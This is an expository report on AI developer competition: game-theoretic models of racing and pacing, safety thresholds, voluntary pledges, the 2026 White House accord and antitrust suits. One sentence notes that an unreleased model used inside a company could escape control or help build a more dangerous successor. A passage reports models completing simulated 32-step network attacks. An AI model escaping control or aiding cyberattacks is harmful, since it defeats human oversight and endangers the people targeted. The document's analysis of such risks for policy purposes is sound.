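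A stronger minimum standard might resemble the approval of new aircraft. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a developer planning a very large training run should first need the regulator's permission, based on the model's details, its expected capabilities and the developer's security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only if it passed every test, and the regulator could attach conditions to its use. Deciding what to test is harder for AI than for aircraft. Regulators know fairly well what makes an aeroplane crash, but the proposal lists specifying the requirements for AI models and designing reliable experiments among its main unsolved problems. The size of the training run may also be a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

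### Enforcement and coverage

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, but a floor stops undercutting only if developers lose more by breaking it than they gain. In the earlier game between two developers, a fine of more than 2 deterred a developer from going fast. If the regulator catches only one violation in five, the fine must exceed 10, which the fast developer could not pay because it earns only 8. When detection is that unreliable, a regulator needs to inspect models before release or have the power to stop them.

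Actual penalties vary widely. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic's revenue every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at that quarter's level for a full year, the maximum EU fine would be about $1.4 billion.

Some violations may never be discovered. *Certified Safe* warns that a developer could use an unapproved model inside the company. A law that applies only when a developer sells a model would not cover this use, even though a model could escape control or help build a more dangerous successor without being sold. The proposal recommends better ways to track computing power and stronger protection for whistleblowers, since employees may be the only people who know about a violation.

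A safety floor can also do harm if it does not cover an important rival. In the race with a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, a floor of 0.5 that covers only the leader lets the unregulated follower win with a safety level just below 0.2, and the risk rises from 70% to 80%.

A law can reach foreign developers by applying to every product sold in a country, wherever the seller is based, as the EU's does. Local firms are then not undercut at home by less careful competitors, although they may still be undercut abroad. Such a law does not work for a race that a developer can win without selling anything in the regulated country, or for a catastrophe that crosses borders. Those dangers require an agreement between governments or control over something every developer needs, such as advanced chips.

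A standard that applies equally to every developer can still favour the largest, because much of the cost of testing and paperwork is the same however much a developer sells. In the market from the earlier merger example, two developers would each earn 16, and a single one would earn 36. If complying with a standard costs each developer a flat 17, only one can stay in business. It earns 36 − 17 = 19, more than the 16 it earned before the law, while customers' gains fall from 32 to 18. A developer that expects to be the survivor would support the standard even if it made nobody safer, so an incumbent's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule works.

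## Voluntary standards and pledges

Where the law leaves developers to write their own safety plans, they can still agree on a common standard. Whether they follow it depends largely on who benefits.

### All or none

Suppose ten developers can each adopt a safety standard that costs 6 and returns 10 times the share of developers who keep it. Only those who keep it get the return, which might come from customers who insist on a safety label once most of the industry carries one, or from a shared testing service that improves as more developers use it. If k developers keep the standard, each of them gains k − 6 and the others get 0.

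If all ten developers keep the standard, each gains 4, and one that left would get nothing. If none keep it, a developer that adopted it alone would lose 5. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria. The tipping point is 60%, where the six developers keeping the standard just break even. If a seventh joins, the standard becomes profitable for all seven, and the rest join too. If one of the six leaves instead, the other five lose money and also leave.

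The incentives change if the standard's benefit is a lower risk of a disaster that would ruin everyone, because developers that ignore the standard get that benefit too.

| Developers keeping the standard | Gain to each keeper | Gain to each outsider, if only keepers benefit | Gain to each outsider, if everyone benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 4 | – | – |

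When everyone benefits from the standard, a developer that drops it saves 6 and reduces its own return by only 1. It gains 5 whatever the others do, so no developer keeps the standard, although all ten would be better off if they all did.

Real safety measures probably lie between these cases. If outsiders get a quarter of the return that keepers get, universal adoption is still stable, but a developer gains by joining only when at least seven others have joined. If outsiders get more than about 44% of the keepers' return, universal adoption is no longer stable.

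Some standards have no tipping point because they are worth most to a developer that stands out by adopting them. Suppose adopting costs 6, a sole adopter gets a return of 10, and each further adopter reduces every adopter's return by 1. The industry then settles at four or five adopters. Adoption is a strategic substitute here because each adopter makes adopting less worthwhile for the others.

### Getting past the tipping point

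A developer that fears being the only one to keep the standard can make its pledge conditional. Suppose each of the ten promises to keep the standard if at least seven sign. If only developers that keep the standard benefit from it, signing is safe, because a signatory has no obligation if fewer than seven sign and gains at least 1 if seven or more do. The threshold should be lower than ten, because if each developer is independently 95% likely to sign, the chance that all ten sign is only 60%, while the chance that at least seven do is 99.9%.

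Conditional pledges are less useful when developers who don't sign also benefit. If the pledges are binding and take effect once at least seven developers sign, exactly seven of the ten sign and gain 1 each, while the other three gain 7 each by staying out. If the pledges are not binding, the seven also have a reason to cheat.

Verification helps developers that would keep the standard if they trusted the others to do so. Suppose all ten developers have signed, only those that keep the standard benefit, and each thinks that any other will keep it with probability p. A developer then expects to gain 9p − 5 by keeping the standard, which is a loss of 0.5 if p is 50% and a gain of 1.3 if audits raise p to 70%. When cheats benefit too, audits change behaviour only if developers caught cheating are penalised. If a developer gains 5 by cheating and loses 10 if caught, audits must catch more than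 half of the cheats to deter cheating.

A large developer can do more than a small one to start adoption. Suppose costs and returns are proportional to sales, adoption is measured by share of sales, and one developer has 40% while four others have 15% each. The four small developers together reach only 60% and break even, but the large developer needs just two of them to reach 70%, which makes the standard profitable. The large developer loses money until they join, so it has reason to adopt first only if it expects them to follow. If developers benefit whether or not they adopt, the small ones have no reason to follow.

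Side payments can cover such early losses. In the original example, a government could pay the first adopter 5, the next 4, and then 3, 2 and 1. After these payments, which total 15, adoption would spread without help. A guarantee against losses would be cheaper, because if developers believed it, all would adopt the standard and none would make a claim. When everyone benefits, even developers that don't adopt the standard, the government would have to pay each developer at least 5 a round for as long as the standard lasted. For ten developers, that is at least 50 a round, more than the 40 they jointly gain.

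### A common floor for danger thresholds

Leading developers publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that they differ in what they cover and how they define danger. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect from it. Anthropic's policy had mentioned cyberattacks without setting a threshold, and in February 2026 the company dropped the category.

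Two models that came out in April 2026 show how developers' voluntary policies can differ. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model "High" under its own policy and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so any cyber safeguards on the model were the company's choice.

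Anterola and colleagues think such differences could cause a race to the bottom. A developer with a weak or vague threshold can claim to be as careful as its rivals while moving faster, which pressures them to weaken their own thresholds. They propose a common minimum standard and a shared way of measuring it, with each developer free to be stricter.

Under one proposal for cyberattacks, developers would strengthen their safeguards once a model's success rate in a simulated attack is distinguishable from zero. Every developer would use the same software and the same budget of 100 million tokens, and would fix the number of attempts in advance. Models succeed more often when they can use more tokens, so without a common budget, a developer could stay below the threshold by allowing fewer tokens.

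The rule applies whenever the lower limit of a confidence interval is above zero. The interval is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result, but with the proposed method, a single success is enough to trigger the rule. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower limit of about 0.25%. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts and a 64% chance in 50.

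The floor for AI that automates AI research is a rate of progress at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. It combines two company thresholds. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", and Anthropic's refers to double the normal rate over a year. Three months at five times the trend and a year at double the trend each produce 12 months of extra progress. By this measure, Mythos Preview did not cross the floor, because Anthropic's capability scores had risen by 16 points in 134 days, or about 44 points a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16 points a year.

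A developer could stay below this floor while making more extra progress than either company's threshold describes. For example, a year at 2.5 times the trend would produce 18 months of extra progress without reaching the fivefold rate. The measure also detects an acceleration only after the faster progress has happened.

Anterola and colleagues do not propose a usable floor for biological weapons, because no single existing test covers the whole process, is hard enough to measure better models and has been independently validated. They describe the cyber floor as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable". Outsiders can repeat the simulated attack, but they would need a developer's internal data to check whether its safeguards keep criminals out. No authority can penalise a developer for missing a shared floor. The proposal would therefore help most with a standard that each developer wants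 to meet if the others do, because developers could see who was meeting it.

### What developers have promised

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 8 of 12 published company policies include conditions for halting development, according to Anterola and colleagues. Many of these policies and some of the later pledges also refer to what rivals do.

| Commitment | Does it depend on rivals? | Can outsiders verify it? | Can anyone enforce it? |
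|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Yes | Partly, since OpenAI must announce any relaxation | Only through laws that hold developers to their plans |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Yes | Partly, but Anthropic judges the size of its own lead | Only through laws that hold developers to their plans |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | It contains no promise by a developer | – | – |
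| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic's does not; OpenAI's matches Anthropic's | Yes, if evaluators have access and can speak freely | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Partly, through auditors | No |

OpenAI's framework has the clearest clause about rivals. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning is that a release adds little danger if a rival's model already offers criminals the same help. But small increases compound, so if five developers in turn each accept a 10% increase in total risk, the risk rises by 61%.

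A single rival can also trigger the clause. In the ten-developer example where only developers that keep the standard benefit, nine can still keep it profitably after one leaves. If all nine had such a clause and used it, one departure would end the standard. OpenAI did not relax its safeguards for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, even though Anthropic's policy required no comparable safeguards for a model that did better in the simulated attack.

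Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy also makes restraint depend on competitors. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The new policy describes safety as "a collective action problem", meaning one in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy therefore does not require a pause in a close race, which is when the models of Armstrong and colleagues predict the most danger.

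Anthropic has since revised the policy at least twice, and its thresholds remain hard to apply. In April the company said it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A developer would not breach a law such as California's by using an exception written into its own plan.

Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, calling for conditions under which developers could slow down together and urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development in a July 2026 statement, which may be the same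 letter. Such pressure is consistent with both a game with a tipping point and a game where every player gains by cheating.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace its progress. He committed Anthropic, without waiting for others, to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. The pledge is less burdensome than a slowdown and could make one easier, because Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more trouble sustaining restraint when they cannot see each other's internal progress.

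President Trump rejected the calls for regulation that accompanied these pledges, but on 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive also met Trump but did not sign. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board.

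The accord's promises do not depend on what rivals do. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the accord's text, in which the companies commit themselves "regardless of whether this is required". But the accord sets no limit on speed or risk. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

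The accord also lacks the shared measurement procedure that Anterola and colleagues recommend. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, it specifies no common auditor or testing method. Six auditors could each approve a different company under a different standard, and the companies would learn little about how careful their rivals are.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories told officials on 3 December that they would form the internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim for a board review by the same day. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date than whether its controls are "robust".

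### How competition law treats these agreements

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements among rivals, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A developer that slows down on its own does not violate this prohibition, because it has made no agreement.

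Safety is a weak defence for an agreement not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable and left that judgment to Congress. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous.

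Common standards are easier to defend, because they can help buyers compare products and let firms compete in other ways, but much depends on who writes them. Makers of steel electrical conduit, for example, packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they were not immune from antitrust liability.

European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts some that bring benefits, provided that consumers get a fair share of them, the restrictions are necessary, and enough competition remains. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. That agreement capped environmental performance. The floor that Anterola and colleagues propose lets any developer exceed it and does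 not tell developers how fast to advance, so it should be legally safer than a pact on speed, though paying a rival to slow down would be riskier than either.

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, in a US court. Huamani reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The evidence they cite includes the July statement and the public replies to Amodei's essay. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to NDTV Profit's *Safety Measure Or Illegal Cartel*.

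The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies reached an agreement and did not merely express similar views. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its part to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November, a judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but did not decide whether the companies broke the law.

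Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption to start work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They may have had different activities in mind. A company can admit evaluators without making an agreement with a rival, but it cannot negotiate a common speed without one.

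The White House accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and set standards, which may raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The president's signature does not remove those concerns, because the Supreme Court said in a 1940 case about oil companies that informal approval by officials gives no immunity. Congress can grant an exemption. The Justice Department can also say in advance that it does not intend to challenge an agreement, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

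### Whether such agreements protect incumbents

An agreement between developers to hold back can raise their profits even if there is no danger. In the earlier product market example, two developers sell 4 units each and earn 16 each. If they agreed to sell 3 each, they would earn 18 each, and their customers' gains would fall from 32 to 18. An agreement to limit capability could also save them money on research.

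Critics at home and abroad suspect such motives. The lead lawyer for the subscribers calls the alleged pact "self-serving". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Amodei's essay mentioned slowing China's progress and widening the American lead. It also quotes the state newspaper China Daily calling the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

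But a pact among a few incumbents can benefit their rivals instead. Suppose three developers in the same market each earn a profit of 9. If two of them agree to act as one seller and the third responds freely, the pair earns 16, or 8 each, while the outsider's profit rises to 16. Incumbents therefore profit from holding back only if their pact covers nearly everyone or something keeps outsiders from expanding. Similarly, a voluntary slowdown by the leaders would give followers time to catch up. A legal limit on everyone's progress, or a shortage of chips, could instead preserve the leaders' advantage.

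The profit motive for slowing down together also depends on how profits change when all developers advance together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's, and they assume that α is larger. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, one unit of progress by both firms raises both profits by 22%, so slowing down together costs them money and they would do it only for fear of a disaster. If the two values were reversed, the same progress would cut both profits by 18%, and the firms would want a pact even if AI were harmless. Anthropic's revenue and margins rose in 2026 while its rivals' models were also improving, which fits the assumption, although growing demand could also explain it.

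Because motives are hard to observe, the terms of an agreement are better evidence of whether it serves safety or collusion. A testing standard that any developer can adopt, and that does not restrict prices, sales or research budgets, is of little use to a cartel, though its fixed costs can still burden small firms. A closed agreement among the leading developers on how fast to advance could serve either purpose, and the public would need an independent estimate of the danger to tell which.

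## When to release and when to hold back

A developer may hold back without any agreement if it benefits from waiting. It can delay releasing a finished product until it knows more about the product's safety, or it can slow down work on its next model. Either way, the result depends on what its rivals do in the meantime.

### Releasing a product early

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or one period later. In a period when a firm has the market to itself, a safe product earns it 1 and an unsafe one costs it L in liability. If both release at the same time, each firm's gain or loss is halved. An early release reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it is not. A firm that waits tests its product privately, but the test may miss a fault. A firm that released a safe product early keeps more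 than half the market when its rival joins, because it has collected users' data and its customers find it hard to switch.

Suppose each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, L is 1 and tests never miss a fault. An early release loses 0.10 on average in the first period (0.45 − 0.55), and the firms learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from a test. Their combined profit would be highest if they all waited. But a first mover keeps 80% of the market, so they may release early anyway. The table shows each firm's expected profit over both periods.

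| First-period choices | Both products safe or both unsafe | Safety of each independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.225 each | 0.349 each |
| One releases, one waits | 0.260 and 0.090 | 0.310 and 0.288 |
| Both release | 0.175 each | 0.299 each |

If the products share faults, each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if they both waited. If the faults are independent, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues attribute this second kind of race to the fear of missing out.

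Similar technology makes early release more attractive because a head start matters only when both products are safe. An unsafe rival product will not be on the market later. Both products are safe 45% of the time if they share the same faults, but only 20% of the time if their faults are independent. The first mover gets an extra 30% of the market, so its expected gain is 0.135 with shared faults and 0.061 with independent faults. With shared faults, the gain exceeds the average loss of 0.10, so a firm will release early even if its rival waits. With independent faults, the gain exceeds only half that loss, which is what a firm bears when both release early, so a firm will release early only if its rival does. If the first mover kept only 70% of the market, two firms whose products had independent faults would both wait.

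When tests are poor, the opposite problem can arise. Suppose the two products have the same faults and a 60% chance of being unsafe, each firm's test catches a fault 75% of the time, and a first mover keeps 60% of the market. If neither firm releases early, each earns 0.069. If only one does, it earns 0.04, while the other learns from the first firm's experience and earns 0.16. If both do, each earns 0.10. Each firm therefore waits for the other to release first, and neither does. Early release is a strategic substitute here, though it was a strategic complement in the first example.

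Waiting loses the firms money in this example, but it may still benefit society. An unsafe product does harm if it is released early. Waiting prevents that harm if both tests catch the fault, which happens 56% of the time. Waiting is better for society under the paper's welfare formula if an unsafe product does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

Choi and colleagues find that liability can correct part of the problem. The right amount is D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm from an unsafe product and C is what customers gain from a safe one for each unit of profit. If D is 100 and C is 3, the firm should pay 25. Charging it the full 100 would make it too cautious, because it receives only a quarter of the benefit of a safe product. This rule only aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, and each firm may still release early to get ahead of the other. The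 paper therefore also considers direct regulation of risky releases and ways to shrink the first mover's advantage, such as public support for open models.

These results hold only if the firm can withdraw a faulty product before it does more harm. If the firm cannot undo a release, it cannot use what it learns from the release, although a rival that waited still can.

### When fear of losing outweighs waiting

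Waiting can also lose its value when only the winner gets anything. Earlier research on investment under uncertainty found that firms may all delay a risky project if the risk is large enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that this result does not hold when a catastrophe would hurt every player equally.

Suppose the first player to deploy a powerful AI has a 40% chance of winning a prize of 10 and a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each player loses D. Going first has an expected payoff of 4 − 0.6D. Letting the rival go first has an expected payoff of −0.6D, because the player who goes second suffers the catastrophe too. Going first is therefore better by 4, however large D is. If D is 100, each player would rather go first and expect −56 than go second and expect −60, although both would get 0 if neither deployed.

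The paper calls this the cancellation effect. It concludes that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because they leave the prize intact. In the example, splitting the prize equally would remove the reason to go first. The paper also finds that making the player who deploys liable for both players' combined loss, 2D, would stop races with a negative expected value.

D cancels out only if the rival will deploy whatever the first player does. The paper justifies this by assuming the race is already under way. The central question in Fudenberg and Koh's models is whether a rival would keep going after seeing the other stop.

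### How fast to advance

In Fudenberg and Koh's main model of racing and pacing, each firm's speed of development lies between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, and the hazard rate may rise as that gap widens.

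A firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB),

where α is larger than β. If α = 2 and β = 1, one unit of progress by the firm alone multiplies its profit by 7.4, one unit by its rival alone multiplies it by 0.37, and one unit by both multiplies it by 2.7.

Firms discount future profits at a rate r, which must exceed α − β. A profit that starts at 1, grows at rate x and faces a constant hazard λ is then worth 1/(r − x + λ). Take g = 0.5, r = 3 and a hazard of 0.9 whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Two firms level with each other and with the threshold can pace, moving at speed g with no danger, or race:

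pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400

racing = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/2.9 = 0.345

Both firms prefer pacing, but whether they can sustain it depends on their strategies. A firm using a Markov strategy chooses its speed based only on the current state, which consists of the two firms' capabilities and the threshold. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, both firms use Markov strategies, and each firm's strategy is a best response to the other's in every possible state. This includes states the firms would never reach by following their strategies, which rules out empty threats.

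### Two cutoffs

Comparing the two formulas above, pacing is worth more than racing if the hazard is greater than

(1 − g)(α − β),

which is 0.5 in the example. Below this cutoff the firms cannot pace forever. A firm that races forever gets at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, because the rival can't go any faster than it does. If that payoff is higher than the pacing payoff, either firm will break away.

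The second cutoff comes from asking whether a firm would slow down if its rival never did. Only a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger, so suppose one firm is ahead and level with the threshold, while its rival races behind it. If the leader paces, its profit changes at the rate gα − β, so pacing would be worth 1/(r + β − gα) = 0.333 if the rival never caught up. Racing is worth 0.345. The leader therefore races, and it will do so as long as the hazard is no greater than

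(1 − g)α,

which is 1 in the example. A leader that slows from speed 1 to speed g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids a hazard of λ. The first cutoff is lower because both firms slow down together there, and each is spared some of the damage its rival's progress would have done.

Pacing and always racing are both Markov perfect equilibria at a hazard of 0.9, which lies between the two cutoffs. At a hazard of 1.2, racing is worth only 0.313, and a leader would do better to pace for a while even against a rival that always races, so a promise to race in every state is no longer credible. At a hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417, and no equilibrium of this kind keeps two level firms pacing forever.

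"Low" risk here means low compared with the growth in profits. At a hazard of 0.4, the probability of a disaster within one unit of time is 33%, and the firms still race because they count only the loss of their own future profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses.

If the hazard rises with the gap, the same cutoffs apply to an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same amount. The effective hazard is higher when firms are more patient, because patient firms care more about the dangerous later stages of a race.

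### When the leader won't wait

At intermediate hazards, whether a leader slows down depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. Suppose the leader is at the threshold, its rival is 0.1 units behind, and the hazard is again 0.9. Pacing until the rival catches up is worth 0.370 to the leader if both then pace, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to race again. Racing immediately is worth 0.345, so the leader waits only if it expects the rival to pace after catching up.

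In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. The larger the leader's lead, the more of its advantage it gives up by waiting. In the example, it waits only if its lead is less than about 0.29 units, meaning it earns up to 2.4 times as much as its rival. With a larger lead it races forever, even though the rival would pace after catching up. This is nearly the opposite of one-shot races, where a leader with a large lead had already won and could use its advantage to take more precautions. The difference is that here more capability always means more profit. Above the upper cutoff, though, a leader at the threshold waits however large its lead.

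The firms may also be too far above the threshold for a pause to be worthwhile. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because their existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms level with each other pause only if they are less than 0.062 units above the threshold, a point that racing firms pass after 0.12 units of time. Even at a hazard of 1.2, where always racing is no longer an equilibrium, the limit is only 0.093 units. Under the pacing strategy, firms beyond the limit race forever. If capability in the real world is already far ahead of safety, the result that high risk favours pacing may be of little help.

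### The threat of renewed racing

A subgame-perfect equilibrium lets firms base their choices on everything that has happened so far, and requires best responses after every possible history. Firms can then use a punishment strategy in which both pace until either one stops, after which both race forever. In the example, a firm that stops pacing gets a payoff of 0.345 instead of 0.400, a loss of 14%.

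The threat is credible because racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is no greater than (1 − g)α. After one firm breaks away, the other does best to race if it expects racing from then on. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard is within that limit, permanent pacing is a subgame-perfect outcome exactly when it is worth at least as much as racing to both firms at every level of capability they will reach. The result holds for many profit functions. With exponential profits, the condition is the same as the lower cutoff.

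A permanent punishment is dangerous if firms can make mistakes. Suppose false alarms arrive at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, and the first one starts the race. Because the firms discount distant profits heavily, their payoff from pacing falls only from 0.400 to 0.398, so they would still accept the arrangement. But a false alarm is certain to come eventually, and after that, at a hazard of 0.9, the chance of surviving the next five units of time is about 1%. The firms might forgive a departure, since both would gain by returning to pacing, but a firm that expects forgiveness has less to fear from breaking away.

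Firms that respond to each other's past behavior can also sustain cooperation that is more dangerous than pacing. If r = 1.2 and the hazard is 0.6, pacing is worth 1.43 to each firm, but each can earn more than 5 if they take turns, with one developing at full speed while the other waits. A firm far ahead of its rival earns enormous profits, and patient firms will wait their turn to earn them. Each turn can carry the leader past the threshold, so the firms are sharing the profits of a risky race. They again threaten to race forever if either firm breaks the pattern.

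Because so many history-dependent strategies are possible, Fudenberg and Koh look for limits that apply to all of them. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff and r + λ exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), both firms race permanently in every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie at the threshold. With α = 2 and β = 1, the sum must exceed 5. A hazard of 0.4 and a discount rate of 5 meet this condition, but the example's discount rate of 3 does not. That lower rate still makes permanent pacing impossible but does not rule out other patterns.

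They also limit the danger in any equilibrium when r is greater than α and g is greater than 0.5. A firm can always pause and rely on its rival's wish to avoid a disaster. This guarantees the firm a minimum payoff, which can in turn support a higher guaranteed payoff at an earlier date. Too much danger would push the firms' average payoff below what each can guarantee itself, so the probability of disaster by any given date has a ceiling. The ceiling cannot rule out racing where racing is an equilibrium, so it can be informative only above the upper cutoff.

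### Hidden models

So far we have assumed that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, but real developers use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Until a firm deploys a capability, its rivals cannot see it and it produces neither profits nor danger.

A firm that secretly starts racing has L units of time before its rival notices and responds. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps permanently because both firms race from then on. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, secret racing is worth

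(1 − e<sup>−2.4L</sup>)/2.4 + e<sup>−2.4L</sup>/2.9.

The first term is the value of racing while the rival still paces, and the second is the value after the rival starts racing too. The total rises from 0.345 with no lag toward 0.417 with a very long one, compared with 0.400 from pacing. Racing and pacing are equally valuable when L = ln(4.31)/2.4, or about 0.61 units of time, and pacing is sustainable if the lag is no longer than that. At that lag, the firm's lead would be 0.30 units, and its profit would be 36% higher than if its rival had kept up.

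| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing (pacing is worth 0.400) | Markov perfect equilibria | Longest lag at which firms can pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | Racing only | None |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | Both | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | Both | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | Pacing only | Any |

The equilibria in the third column assume no lag. With a lag, firms can no longer see the full state, so the lags in the last column are based on Nash equilibrium, a weaker test than Markov perfection. Under that test, racing by both firms remains an equilibrium outcome at every lag, even when the hazard is high.

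When the hazard is high, secrecy does not undermine pacing, because a firm would not want to race past the threshold even if its rival never found out. Openness matters most when the hazard is intermediate, because firms then refrain from racing only for fear of a rival's response.

The example's unit of time is arbitrary, so the figure of 0.61 is not a forecast for real developers. If the unit is ten years, the firms discount profits at 30% a year, the hazard is 9% a year and the longest lag is about six years. If the unit is one year, the rates of discounting, profit, progress and danger are all ten times as high, and the longest lag is about seven months.

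Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, but only if rivals learned what the evaluators found. An evaluator who reports only to the company's board might make the company's models safer, but would not help a rival detect secret racing.

The assumption that hidden models are harmless is also doubtful, since a model can be dangerous before it is sold. If hidden models are dangerous, a firm that races secretly takes on the risk before it earns the extra profit, which makes secret racing less attractive. But the disaster could then happen before the rival notices anything.

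### Stopping for good

In the main model, a firm that pauses can restart at any time, and an AI model above the threshold stays dangerous during the pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that a firm that stops developing can never restart and that only new progress creates danger. Once both firms have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built at no further risk.

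Suppose profits have the same form as before, with α = 2 and β = 1, and the hazard equals the leading firm's capability. If the firms could agree to stop together, they would stop when the hazard reached α − β = 1, and the total risk of disaster up to that point would be 39%. In equilibrium, they stop when the hazard reaches α = 2, and the total risk is 86%. If one firm stopped at 1, the other would continue to 2, because the gain from going on alone would outweigh the risk. At 2, going on alone is no longer worthwhile, so a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too.

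This result requires each firm to see immediately when the other stops. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, then in some equilibria neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With faster news, both stop eventually, but each would prefer to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. The firms may therefore go further than they would with immediate news.

Firms may also doubt that their rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh model this doubt in a case where two rational firms would be content to stop immediately if both did. If they trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. With enough trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes small.

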